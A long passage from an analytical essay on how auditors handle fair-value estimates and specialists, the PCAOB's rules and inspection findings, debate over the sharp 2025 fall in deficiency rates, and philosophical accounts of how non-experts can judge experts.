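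More specialist work was also associated with higher fees and lower profits on the audit. The client pays for part of the extra work and the firm absorbs the rest of the cost. An engagement partner responsible for the budget therefore has a reason to limit specialists' hours, although the protection their work offers before jurors is a reason to increase them.

Studies of tax experts, whom the PCAOB does not count as specialists, have the same problem. In *Auditor-Employed Tax Experts and Audit Quality*, Zimmerman, Minutti-Meza and colleagues found that these experts account for about 5% of audit hours. Greater involvement was associated with more tax-related restatements and more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's internal controls. The researchers concluded that the experts help to detect weak controls but do not eliminate the risk of misstatement. Another version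 of the paper, *The Role of In-house Tax Experts in Audit Engagements*, also reported more cautious tax estimates where experts had worked more hours. Finding a flaw is bad news about the company but a success for the auditor, so the number of weaknesses found depends on both the client's problems and the expert's skill.

### Auditors' own experience with fair values

Ahn, Hoitash and Hoitash (2020), in *Auditor Task-Specific Expertise*, studied auditors' own fair-value experience rather than the help they got from specialists. They measured audit quality by later restatements of fair values and by comment letters, in which SEC staff question a company's filing. Audit offices with more experience of Level 3 values had better results on these measures. Experience with Level 2 values made no difference, and neither did the fair-value experience of the firm as a whole.

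Companies whose auditors had more fair-value expertise also spent less dealing with any comment letters they received, and their disclosures were better. Their share prices tracked the Level 3 figures more closely, which suggests that investors found those figures more useful.

This approach reduces the bias from sending specialists to riskier audits, since an office does not gain years of Level 3 experience just because one client's forecast looks doubtful. But companies choose their auditors, and a company that takes its valuations seriously may look for an experienced office and would have had better figures anyway. Hoitash and Hoitash, in *Clients benefit when auditors specialize in complex accounts and transactions*, advise companies with large fair values to consider switching to an auditor with the right expertise. The advice is probably harmless, but it goes further than an association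 can support.

An experienced office might also have better valuation staff. *Fair Value Audit Quality, Audit Partners' Expertise, and In-house Specialists' Skills*, a University of Alberta project that won a grant in 2024, aims to study partners' own fair-value expertise together with their firm's central resources, including its specialists, on the grounds that earlier studies could not separate the two. The finding that firm-wide experience did not matter is weak evidence against this objection, because specialists shared across the firm should help every office. But if the best valuers work in the cities with the most Level 3 clients, their skill would look like the local auditors' experience.

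Song, in *Auditor Specialization in Securities' Industries and Insurer's Fair Value Reporting*, compared individual securities held by insurers. Insurers invest in many industries, and their audit firm may know some much better than others. Song found that insurers' fair values were of higher quality for securities from industries in which the audit firm specialised. The link was stronger where the value was more uncertain and where insurers inflated their fair values. An insurer has one auditor for its whole portfolio, so the choice of auditor is less likely to explain this result than the result of the study of audit offices.

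*Auditor Expertise in Initial Goodwill Recognition and Subsequent Impairment Outcomes* (2026) examines whether the expertise an auditor gains when a client first values its goodwill affects how the client later accounts for it. Griffith's experience as an auditor suggests that such expertise can build slowly. One of her clients made more than 200 acquisitions in three years, and she audited the resulting estimates with the help of valuation specialists. The work became easier, but she recalled in the Wisconsin article that she had struggled to pick up bits of the specialists' knowledge, even with a master's degree in finance.

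### What changed under the PCAOB's new rules

Griffith and Hammersley predicted that the PCAOB's amended rules would change practice only slightly. The PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of New Requirements for Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2022) contains the first results from audits under those rules. It covers the new standard on estimates and the new rules on specialists together because both took effect on the same date.

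In August 2021, the PCAOB's staff surveyed 17 American audit firms. They then interviewed 31 engagement partners from those firms about audits with complex estimates and extensive use of specialists. They spoke to 12 chairs of audit committees, the board committees that oversee the audit, and to 9 company finance officers. They also used 14 comment letters and an analysis of the PCAOB's own inspection data. The staff chose firms and audits that the rules were likely to affect most because they were trying to find the upper limit of the effect.

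About a third of the 17 firms reported that the rules had improved their auditing. The others reported limited effects and generally said their policies had already met the new requirements. The partners described small improvements, such as more attention to the separate parts of an estimate during planning, better coordination with specialists and fuller documentation. Most estimated that the extra work took less than 1% of total audit hours, and none had raised fees because of the rules. Most of the audit committee chairs and finance officers had noticed no difference, though a few had seen auditors question company specialists more closely.

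Firms spent far more time preparing for the rules than complying with them on each audit. The four largest firms averaged 48,700 hours of staff training, or 23,900 without one firm that reported much more than the others. The eight smallest firms in the survey averaged 1,100 hours. At those firms, partners did three quarters of the work of implementing the rules, whereas the largest firms could hand most of it to less senior staff.

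In the inspection data, auditors used specialists more often after the rules took effect. The chance that an audit used a specialist from the audit firm's own staff rose by 4.8 percentage points, and the chance that the auditor used the work of a company specialist rose by 10.5 points. Smaller audit firms accounted for both increases. The use of outside specialists hired by the auditor did not change measurably, despite their advantage with juries. Where audit firms used their own specialists, the hours per audit stayed about the same, but the share spent in the preliminary phase rose by 2.3 percentage points.

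The PCAOB's staff did not credit the rules with all of this. Every firm had to follow the rules from the same date, so there was no group of audits without them to compare. Other accounting and auditing rules changed around the same time, and the pandemic was disrupting companies' forecasts, which may have made more estimates uncertain and increased the need for specialists regardless of the rules. The increase in the use of company specialists is particularly hard to interpret, since it could mean that more auditors were checking those specialists' work properly or that more were simply relying on it.

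The firms said they already met the new requirements, which is plausible for their manuals, but Griffith's interviewees described practices that manuals do not control. A firm can require a written agreement between auditors and specialists and still have managers who delete inconvenient paragraphs. The partners the PCAOB interviewed were describing their own audits to their regulator, and few people in that position would mention such deletions. Fuller documentation is an improvement if it records disagreements, but files can also get longer without recording any.

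The rules may have had more effect than these figures show. The PCAOB proposed them in 2017, so firms had years to change their practice before the comparison began, and the review would count any early improvement as part of the baseline. Some effects may also take longer to appear. According to the PCAOB's web page on the review, *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements* (2022), the timing of a more comprehensive review has not been decided, and by June 2026 the page listed only the 2022 analysis.

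Four of the smaller firms in the survey also reported a shortage of specialists, which firms mostly blamed on the pandemic and a busy market for mergers. Financial Executives International's *CCR Responds to PCAOB Interim Analysis of Estimates and Specialists Auditing Requirements*, a comment letter from a committee of finance executives at large companies, reported that the rules had not strained the supply of qualified people. Both could be right, since the largest audit firms employ their own valuers and smaller firms may have to compete for them.

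### Where laboratory and field results agree

Experiments and field studies agree most closely that auditors' own knowledge is valuable. In the experiment with the investment portfolio, auditors with more fair-value expertise planned a more critical audit of an outside firm's valuation. In the studies by Ahn and colleagues and by Song, auditors with more relevant experience had clients with better figures. The uneven division of the experiment's 68 participants might explain its result, and companies' choice of auditor might explain the field results, including those on restatements at listed companies, but neither problem could explain both.

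Experimental and field findings on specialists are compatible, given what each kind of study can measure. Griffith's dissertation experiment gave every auditor a specialist's memo and tested whether they used it. Field studies mostly record whether a specialist took part and for how long. If auditors trust most of their clients and make little use of specialists' warnings about clients they trust, the average benefit of an hour of specialist work will look small even if the work is excellent. This could explain why heavier use of specialists is not associated with fewer restatements, but so could the assignment of specialists to the hardest audits, and the published results cannot separate the two explanations.

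In the field, audits that use specialists tend to have tougher outcomes. Cannon and Bedard found more proposed corrections on these audits, and the inspection data show more goodwill write-downs. Griffith's experiment suggests that both the specialist and the auditor's suspicion contribute to such results. On a real audit, the suspicious partner is also the one who calls the specialist, so some of the difference in the field data comes from the partner's suspicion rather than from the specialist.

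None of these field studies tests Griffith's main result, that auditors use a specialist's warning only when they are already worried. To test it, a researcher would need the specialists' original memos from many audits, a record of how risky the auditors thought each client was before reading the memo, and what happened to the estimate afterwards. Audit files, which PCAOB inspectors already read, should contain most of this. The original memos are the hardest part to obtain, because the audit team may have edited the versions in the files.

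## What audit inspectors find in audits of estimates

PCAOB inspectors are among the few outsiders who read audit files. After the audit firm has issued its opinion, in most cases within seven months, they compare the auditor's work on parts of the accounts with the auditing standards. They can also question the people who did the work, but they see the file only in its finished form, after any edits by the audit team.

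### How inspectors choose audits

Every year, the PCAOB inspects each firm that reports on more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. According to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms in 2024, mostly audits of 2023 accounts. Firms have no say in which audits the inspectors choose.

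Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, partly so that firms cannot predict the choice. In 2024 they looked for regional banks and mutual funds with Level 3 investments, companies that had bought other companies, and companies with large assets that might have lost value, such as debt secured on commercial property. These all have large estimates in their accounts, so the inspected audits probably contain more difficult estimates than audits in general.

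Inspectors review only parts of an audit. They usually focus on areas that are complex, that are more likely to contain a material misstatement, or that auditors have gotten wrong before. They also review some routine areas for variety, and found a deficiency in 15% of those in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

An inspector who finds a problem discusses it with the audit team. If the inspector still thinks there is a deficiency, the firm receives a written comment and may reply. The PCAOB then decides which part of the public report the finding belongs in. Part I.A covers audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, such as telling the audit committee too little, and Part I.C covers breaches of the independence rules. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay confidential unless the firm fails to fix them within a year.

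The next table compares the two ways of choosing audits to inspect. The Part I.A figures for 2024 are what the staff expected when they wrote the update.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, any deficiency | 67% | 76% |
| Random choice, Part I.A deficiency | 39% | 19% |
| Risk-based choice, any deficiency | 67% | 74% |
| Risk-based choice, Part I.A deficiency | 40% | 37% |

In 2023, the riskier audits did no worse than the random ones. A year later, the Part I.A rate for random audits had halved, while the rate for riskier audits had barely changed. Over the same year, the share of audits with any deficiency rose in both groups, so inspectors were finding deficiencies more often but judging fewer of them serious enough for Part I.A. Firms may have fixed their worst problems and left the smaller ones, or the PCAOB may have become more willing to treat a deficiency as minor, and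 these percentages are consistent with both explanations.

### What a Part I.A deficiency means

If an auditor accepted the 3% growth rate behind the $714 million business after only a conversation with management, an inspector would probably report a Part I.A deficiency. The deficiency would stand even if the business then sold for $800 million, because the auditor had no good reason for the opinion on the day of signing. An auditor who did everything the standards require could also pass a figure that later proved far too high, and the inspector would have nothing to report. The deficiency rate therefore measures how often auditors did too little work in the areas that inspectors examined, not how often the accounts were wrong.

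According to PCAOB staff, a Part I.A finding means that nobody could rely on the audit opinion as reasonable assurance when it was issued. It does not necessarily mean that the accounts contain a material misstatement, and inspectors usually lack the information to tell. Firms often do the missing work later, which may confirm the original opinion or reveal an error that the company has to correct.

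The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which speaks for the profession, also distinguishes deficient audits from misstated accounts. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), it warns that inspection results may not be representative of a firm's audits and notes that only one of 312 inspected audits led to a restatement. If those were the audits inspected at the six largest US firms, where 13% of inspected audits had a Part I.A deficiency in 2025, then about 40 of them were deficient.

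That is reassuring about cash or stock, where the extra work can establish the right figure, but less so about estimates. When the reasonable range runs from $625 million to $833 million, a firm that returns to a deficient audit will nearly always be able to find support for $714 million, and it has a strong incentive to do so. An estimate that lacked support in the original audit can therefore stand after the extra work even if it is not a good one.

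The Part I.A rate also reflects auditors' work on internal controls, the company's own procedures for preventing and catching errors. Auditors of larger companies must give an opinion on these controls as well as on the accounts, and 59% of the audits inspected in 2024 included both opinions. An audit can appear in Part I.A because the team tested a control badly, even if its work on the estimate was sound.

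### Failures in planning

PCAOB staff published a paper on specialists in February 2025 and another, *Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025), in May. These papers and the update on 2024 describe the recurring failures. The staff took their examples from inspections but did not name the firms or companies, or say how often each failure occurs. The May paper concerns firms that audit smaller companies.

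The earliest failures occur during risk assessment, before the auditor tests any numbers. According to PCAOB staff, auditors in some audits did not consider information, in the company's annual filings or elsewhere, that contradicted their risk assessment or the company specialist's report. Suppose a company's annual filing warns investors that its largest customer may leave, but the appraiser's report assumes steady sales, and the audit team relies on the report and rates the forecast as low risk. The team could find this conflict without valuation training by comparing the two documents.

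Some audit teams found contradictory evidence later in the audit but never revised their risk assessment. Others identified the risk in a fair value but did no testing that addressed it. A mistake at this stage affects the rest of the audit, because the assessed risk determines how much evidence the auditor collects.

Some firms guard against this with a matrix that compares the company specialist's assumptions and conclusions with related information elsewhere in the accounts, and the auditor has to address every mismatch. One firm that audits smaller companies notes how a misstatement could arise in each element of the calculation. For the $714 million, someone would have to write down what could make next year's $50 million cash flow wrong. A person answering that question is fairly likely to think of too little reinvestment, and much less likely to think of it when asked whether 3% growth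 is reasonable.

The second planning failure is not using a specialist. Inspectors found that some auditors had tested an area on their own without the knowledge, skill or ability to do it properly. This agrees with the interviews in which some auditors were too confident that they could handle a fair value alone, and with the SEC's finding that KPMG had not properly staffed the Miller Energy audit. The staff recommend practices that some firms already follow. Some keep their specialists involved from risk assessment to the final report, and some smaller firms hire a specialist when they need one, though a small firm may not be able to find one in the busy season.

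### Failures in testing

In other audits, the company had used a specialist, and inspectors found that the auditor had put the specialist's report in the audit file without evaluating it. The update on 2024 describes less extreme cases in audits of goodwill and other long-lived assets. Teams did not test the company's information that the specialist had relied on, did not ask whether the specialist's method was appropriate, or did nothing beyond reading the company's own memos about an estimate.

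This can easily happen because the report is long and technical, a qualified person has signed it, and the file looks complete once the report is included. In terms of the earlier calculation with three checkers, this auditor always defers, so the audit removes none of the specialist's errors.

One firm responded by adding a step to its partners' checklist. The engagement partner and the quality reviewer must both confirm that the team has tested all significant inputs to estimates from specialists the company hired. Some other firms now have the quality reviewer look at the completed work on estimates whether or not the team found a significant risk. The second change is more interesting because it makes the reviewer less dependent on what the team has flagged.

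The May paper deals mostly with assumptions. Some auditors never identified which assumptions were significant, so they could have tested them only by chance. Others did not find out how management had analysed the effect of different assumptions on its critical estimates. Besides the auditors already mentioned who did little more than recalculate, some only traced the assumptions to a document, which auditors call vouching. For example, an auditor can vouch the 3% growth rate by finding it in an industry report, but this does not show that the business will grow at that rate.

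An assumption can also be hard to recognise. The length of a forecast may appear in the spreadsheet only as the number of columns, and in some impairment tests auditors did not evaluate it. Suppose a company owns a patented product that brings in $10 million a year, and buyers would want a 10% return. The product is worth about $61 million today if the income lasts ten years, and about $76 million, nearly a quarter more, if it lasts fifteen.

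A bank typically sorts its commercial loans into grades by risk and applies a higher loss rate to the worse grades. If it expects to lose 1% on one grade and 5% on another, putting $200 million of loans in the better grade by mistake understates the expected losses by $8 million. Inspectors found that some audit teams tested the grades on a sample that did not represent all the loans. Some also did nothing to test the assumptions behind a bank's unallocated reserve, an extra allowance not tied to particular loans, where management has the most freedom to choose the number.

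The same weakness appears in tests of controls. A company may have a senior manager review the forecast before it goes into the impairment test, and the auditor may want to rely on that review. In some audits, the team did not find out what the manager had done to assess the projected revenue growth and costs, which a signature on the forecast does not show.

PCAOB staff also describe auditors who overlooked the non-financial data that went to the specialist, such as an oil company's geological measurements or the employee records behind a pension estimate, usually called the census. These auditors had properly tested the financial data and understood the main assumptions and methods.

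These data can matter as much as any assumption. Suppose a pension plan lists 20,000 people and reports an obligation of $2 billion, or $100,000 per person. If the list leaves out 400 former employees who are still owed pensions, each worth half that average, the obligation is $20 million too low, even if the actuary chose every assumption well. That would be twice the materiality of the company in the impairment example. For an oil field, engineers often start from the volume of rock that holds oil, so if the company's records overstate the thickness of that rock by 10%, the estimated quantity of oil also rises by 10%.

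Checking an employee list is ordinary audit work. An auditor can pick names from the payroll and look for them in the census, then do the reverse. To check seismic data, an auditor may need a second engineer. Testing the underlying data is easy to forget because it falls between the auditor's profession and the specialist's, and it was the task that Griffith and Hammersley's interviewees mentioned least often.

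Most of these failures concern work that an accountant could have done, such as reading the annual filing, opening the appraiser's report or counting the pensioners. This may reflect how inspections work as much as how audits fail, because missing work is easy for an inspector to spot and hard for a firm to deny. If an auditor did all the required steps but accepted a forecast with an implausible return on new investment, the file would look complete, and an inspector might well pass it. The staff's examples therefore probably understate failures of judgment.

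### How many of the findings concern estimates

The PCAOB's update lists the parts of the accounts with the most findings in 2024: revenue, inventory, accounts affected by buying another company, investment securities, expected loan losses, and long-lived assets including goodwill. It gives no deficiency rate for estimates alone, but the last four consist largely of estimates. The staff add that failures to test estimates properly cause deficiencies in many accounts, including several on the list.

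The staff most often found problems with estimates and significant assumptions in revenue recognition, business combinations, and the forecasts behind impairment tests and fair values. Their example for revenue is the standalone selling price, which can be an estimate.

A company that sells several things for one price has to split that price in proportion to their standalone selling prices, which are what each would sell for separately. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 for a machine with three years of service. If the company estimates a standalone selling price of $600 for each, it records $500 for the machine at once and spreads the other $500 over three years. If it raises its estimate for the machine to $800, it records $571 at once, so it records $71 of revenue earlier on the same sale. Over 100,000 sales, that is $7.1 million.

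Nobody outside the PCAOB can work out what share of findings involve estimates, but the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency in an estimate cannot exceed the share with any Part I.A deficiency. In 2025 that upper limit was 23% overall and 8% at the four largest firms.

### The fall in deficiency rates

The Part I.A rate for all inspected firms was 46% in 2023. The PCAOB first estimated the 2024 rate at 39% and has since revised it to 38%. Its staff update on 2025, released on 22 October 2026, puts the rate at 23%. Jha (2026) reports the figures by type of firm in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. Inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms.

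| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, so their deficiency rate matters most to investors. It was 26% in 2023. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The other two firms in the top six did much worse, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

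The rate fell within every group of US firms, so a change in the mix of firms cannot explain much of the overall fall. It may explain part of it, because the PCAOB inspected 28 fewer firms in 2025 than in 2024, and most of those missing were presumably small firms inspected every three years, which tend to have high rates.

### Inspections in other countries

Canada's improvement came a year earlier. The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB, 2026) found significant problems in 34% of the audit files it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. It inspected 120 files in 2025, so the last drop amounts to about one file. The board's outgoing chief executive credited the emphasis on firms' systems of quality management for the improvement. In March 2026 the CPAB began publishing reports on individual firms, which may eventually show which Canadian findings involve estimates.

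Regulators from 52 jurisdictions contributed to the 2025 survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of the inspected audits had at least one finding, up from 34% the year before. The rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% by 2022, but about half of that improvement has since been lost.

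The UK's FRC published a single report with examples of good practice and the key findings from its 2023–24 and 2024–25 inspections of the twelve largest audit firms (CAQ, 2025).

The Canadian and international rates, like the American ones, are for whole audits, not for estimates alone. They are also a poor basis for ranking countries, because a regulator that picks riskier audits, or counts smaller faults as findings, will report a higher rate for the same quality of work. Changes over time within one country are a better guide, and neither the Canadian nor the international figures show a fall comparable to the American one in 2025.

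### Whether the American fall is too large

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, doubts that audits improved as much as the Big Four's results suggest. He explains why in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026. The rate for 2025 was 8%. He calculates that it would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14% if the trend starts in 2023. Progress sped up as the rate got closer to zero, when one would expect it to slow.

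His most striking example is EY, whose rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone produced the last drop at 1 in 6,000. He had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, do the calculation and says he checked it.

The sum is easy to redo. With 64 audits a year, 28% is 18 audits and 5% is 3. If nothing had changed between the two years, the best estimate of the underlying rate would be 21 out of 128, or 16.4%. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount by which such differences normally vary:

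z = (18/64 − 3/64) / √(0.164 × 0.836 × (1/64 + 1/64)) = 0.234 / 0.0655 = 3.58

A fall that large would happen by chance about once in 5,800 times, so Kramer's figure is right for the test he used. Other reasonable choices give a higher probability that it happened by chance.

| Calculation | Odds by chance |
|---|---|
| Standard test, a fall at least this large | 1 in 5,800 |
| Standard test, a change this large in either direction | 1 in 2,900 |
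| Exact count of the possibilities, a fall at least this large | 1 in 3,600 |
| Exact count, allowing for the choice of the most striking of four firms | About 1 in 900 |

Luck remains a poor explanation in all of these calculations. But they assume that each audit is a separate random draw, and inspected audits are not, because inspectors choose many of them for their risk. The audits within a firm also share training and templates, so one bad template can produce five findings in one year and none after the firm replaces it. This makes large swings more common than the test assumes. For all four firms together, Kramer gives odds of 1 in 14,000, and the same reservations apply. The test can more or less rule out luck, but it can't show whether the audits got better, the inspectors picked easier ones, or somebody removed findings, and Kramer does not claim that it can.

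He suspects the third. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and a large law firm has told audit firms that there has never been a better time to challenge findings. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one. Last year the Big Four's reports all had the same date in February. This year KPMG's and Deloitte's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which would make sense if some firms had contested their findings. Kramer thinks the board is more likely to have intervened than the SEC, because an SEC review would normally have left a redacted report on the PCAOB's website and he found none. He notes that the PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and asks whether they stayed out of any dispute over its report. He has no evidence that they took part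 in one, and he calls his own argument speculation piled on speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

The profession, including the CAQ, attributes the better results to firms' work on problems that earlier inspections identified. The PCAOB's staff gave a similar explanation for 2024, crediting more in-person work, better training for junior staff, closer supervision and stronger national offices. Some evidence on timing supports this explanation. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported in September 2025 that preliminary results for the six largest firms were already better than in 2024, and the present chairman took office only in February 2026. Findings could still have been deleted after those early results, but the new board cannot have caused the whole fall.

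Kramer's trend also starts in a bad year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives Big Four rates of 12% for 2020 and 16% for 2021, before the jump to 26%. Compared with the 2020 rate, the 8% is a new low but not an implausible one.

The October update, which came out after Kramer wrote, raises another problem for his argument. The steepest fall was at the other US firms with annual inspections, from 52% to 18%. These firms are much smaller than the Big Four and have less political influence, so favouritism towards the largest firms is unlikely to explain their improvement. A general softening of inspections would explain it better, but it should also have lowered the rate for foreign members of the global networks, which rose slightly. That rise is only weak evidence against a general softening, because different foreign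 firms are inspected each year.

The rates could also have fallen because inspectors changed how they work, even if no one intervened. The plan for 2025 does not suggest that they would choose easier audits, since King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities* says that inspectors meant to concentrate on industries with more deficiencies. But the rate also depends on how many areas they examine in each audit. If each area had an independent 10% chance of a deficiency, inspectors would find at least one deficiency in 34% of audits when they examined four areas and in 19% when they examined two. A regulator short of staff could therefore cut its deficiency rate nearly in half by examining fewer areas, without any audit getting better.

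The largest firms' audits probably improved, but probably by less than a drop from 20% to 8% suggests. How much less is unknown. PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis said in October that the organisation was still working out what had produced the results.

Two comparisons would help explain the fall in the 2025 rates. The PCAOB could publish the rates for randomly chosen audits beside those for risk-based ones, as it did for 2024. If improvement in ordinary audits drove the fall, it should show most clearly in the random group. The second would compare the draft reports with the final ones. Kramer points out that the PCAOB lets firms discuss their confidential findings with clients' audit committees, so a committee can ask whether its auditor had findings removed.

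Later years may not settle the question, because the inspection method is about to change. Besides the planned shift towards quality control systems, Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments to identify risky clients and parts of the accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know their clients far better than inspectors do, so their assessments will often identify the right places to look. But they will miss the client whose annual filing contradicted its appraiser's report if the audit team never noticed the contradiction.

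## Judging work one cannot do oneself

A partner who accepts the $714 million valuation relies on work they could not have done. The philosopher John Hardwig called such reliance blind, because a layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson may still have reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. For example, someone who cannot check the proof of a difficult theorem has more reason to believe it if a mathematics professor states it than if a nine-year-old does.

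*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper, points out that someone who hears experts disagree can assess either the issue or the experts. Goldman chose to assess the experts because their training gives them too great an advantage over the listener on the issue. Auditing standards require an auditor to do both. How far an auditor can assess the issue depends on what kind of expertise the auditor has.

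### Contributory, interactional and referred expertise

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. A valuer on the audit firm's staff has it if they can turn a forecast and market data into a defensible value for the business.

Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. An auditor has it if they can follow a valuer's reasons for a discount rate and raise objections that the valuer has to take seriously, even if they could not calculate the rate themselves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) argues that people acquire this ability by talking with practitioners over a long period. Harry Collins, a sociologist, developed the idea partly from his experience among physicists who search for gravitational waves.

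The two sociologists make the bold claim, which they accept may be wrong, that someone with only interactional expertise can do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They test it with the imitation game, in which a judge questions a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Collins passed as a physicist after nearly ten years among them, but the test excluded mathematical questions, which are common in a valuer's work. A sceptical reviewer of an earlier book by the pair, writing in Physics World, objected that they were generalising from a single, if very thorough, case study.

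Referred expertise is experience in one field that helps someone judge work in another. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, discuss interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. The directors had to make technical decisions in sciences to which they had never contributed research, and they needed the scientists to respect those decisions. Collins and Sanders attribute the directors' success to interactional and referred expertise.

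An audit partner who has spent years questioning actuaries about insurance reserves brings referred expertise to a goodwill valuation. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) divides this expertise into two kinds. The partner might know from insurance that a small change in a discount rate has a large effect on the value of distant payments, and apply that to the goodwill. This is technical referred expertise, and it works only if the partner also has interactional expertise in valuation. The partner might also have learned that experts who promote one method tend to exaggerate the faults of others. This is referred discrimination, which requires no valuation knowledge but helps the partner judge the appraiser more than the 10% discount rate.

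### Five grounds for trusting an expert

Goldman considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. An audit partner is in this position when the company's appraiser defends a discount rate of 10% and the audit firm's valuer thinks it should be 12%. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use, and auditing standards have a rough counterpart for each.

| Ground for trust | Closest audit requirement | Weakness in an audit |
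|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Evaluate methods and significant assumptions, and resolve contradictions | The partner can follow only part of the argument |
| Agreement of other experts | Compare the estimate with other evidence, such as an independent expectation | The experts may depend on each other or on the same source |
| Appraisal by third parties | Assess qualifications, experience and reputation | A good valuer can produce a bad valuation |
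| Interests and biases | Assess ties to the company | A whole profession may share a bias |
| Track record | Compare earlier estimates with what happened | Many values are never tested by a sale |

A novice can check some parts of an expert's argument but has to take others on trust. An accountant can confirm that sales grew by 1% a year, but may not know whether a small business should have a higher discount rate than a large one. Goldman suggests that the novice can still learn something from how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more, although a polished speaker can give the same impression.

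Only someone who sees the debate has this evidence. When auditors filter the messages between the specialist and the client and then edit the memo, as Griffith's interviewees described, the partner sees both conclusions but very little of how each side answered the other.

Agreement among experts is useful only if it depends on the facts. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that a claim is true. If expert X believes the claim, the odds are multiplied by

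P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false)

If expert Y then agrees, they are multiplied again by

P(Y agrees with X, if it is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if it is false)

Suppose the partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the business is worth at least $700 million. The appraiser would support that claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The appraiser's support therefore triples the odds and raises the probability to 75%.

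Suppose the audit firm's valuer agrees with appraisers 80% of the time, whether the appraiser is right or wrong. The second ratio is then 1, so the valuer's agreement leaves the probability that the appraiser is right at 75%. The valuer's approval provides no evidence, even though they reject one appraisal in five and may have a reputation for toughness. If the valuer instead agrees 90% of the time when the appraiser is right and 45% when the appraiser is wrong, the odds double again and the probability rises to about 86%.

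Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as a valuer does when developing an independent expectation. Or the expert can start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first expert did not consider, and agree only if those objections fail. A valuer who tests the company's process can do this, but not by merely checking that each assumption falls within a range.

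Credentials also depend on agreement, because a professional body certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. If those methods are poor, the certificate shows only that the holder has learned them. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's criticism of the mental health profession, which awards many credentials although Dawes doubted its expertise.

Novices can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than they can judge the quality of the expert's work. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An auditor can read the appraiser's contract and ask how much other work the company gives the appraiser. But if most appraisers earn their living from companies that prefer high values, the whole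 profession may be biased towards high values, and neither a second opinion nor a certificate would show this.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record, when available, may be a novice's best source of evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anyone can check. His example is a predicted solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Most people cannot tell now whether the prediction is right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see.

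An auditor can check an actuary's forecasts of insurance claims in a similar way once the insurer has paid the claims. Many fair values, like the one in the impairment example, are never tested this way, so track record is the weakest of the five grounds for judging them. An appraiser's good record with office buildings, which sell more often, is only indirect evidence about the price of a business nobody has tried to sell. The experiment on clients' past accuracy suggests that auditors can easily give such evidence too much weight.

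Credentials are also weaker evidence of expertise when experts lack track records. Goldman argues that once some experts have proved themselves, a novice can reasonably trust the people they train and recommend. In a field where few estimates are ever tested, the experts doing the training and recommending may not have proved themselves either.

### Whether auditors need to know valuation

The argument against requiring auditors to have valuation knowledge starts with what they already know about the company. They have read its contracts and board minutes, and they may know that a write-down would breach a loan agreement, or that the finance director raised the forecast after seeing the first result of the impairment test. A valuer who spends a few weeks on one estimate is unlikely to find this out.

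Collins and colleagues call this local discrimination, the ability to judge a technical claim from knowledge of the people and place behind it. Their example is the nuclear plant at Sellafield in north-west England. Local people needed no nuclear physics to doubt the plant's reassurances, because it had been less than open with them before. An auditor who knows that management has already changed the forecast once can doubt the $714 million on similar grounds. Learning valuation also leaves an auditor less time to read contracts, and the failures that PCAOB inspectors described were mostly in work that an accountant could have done.

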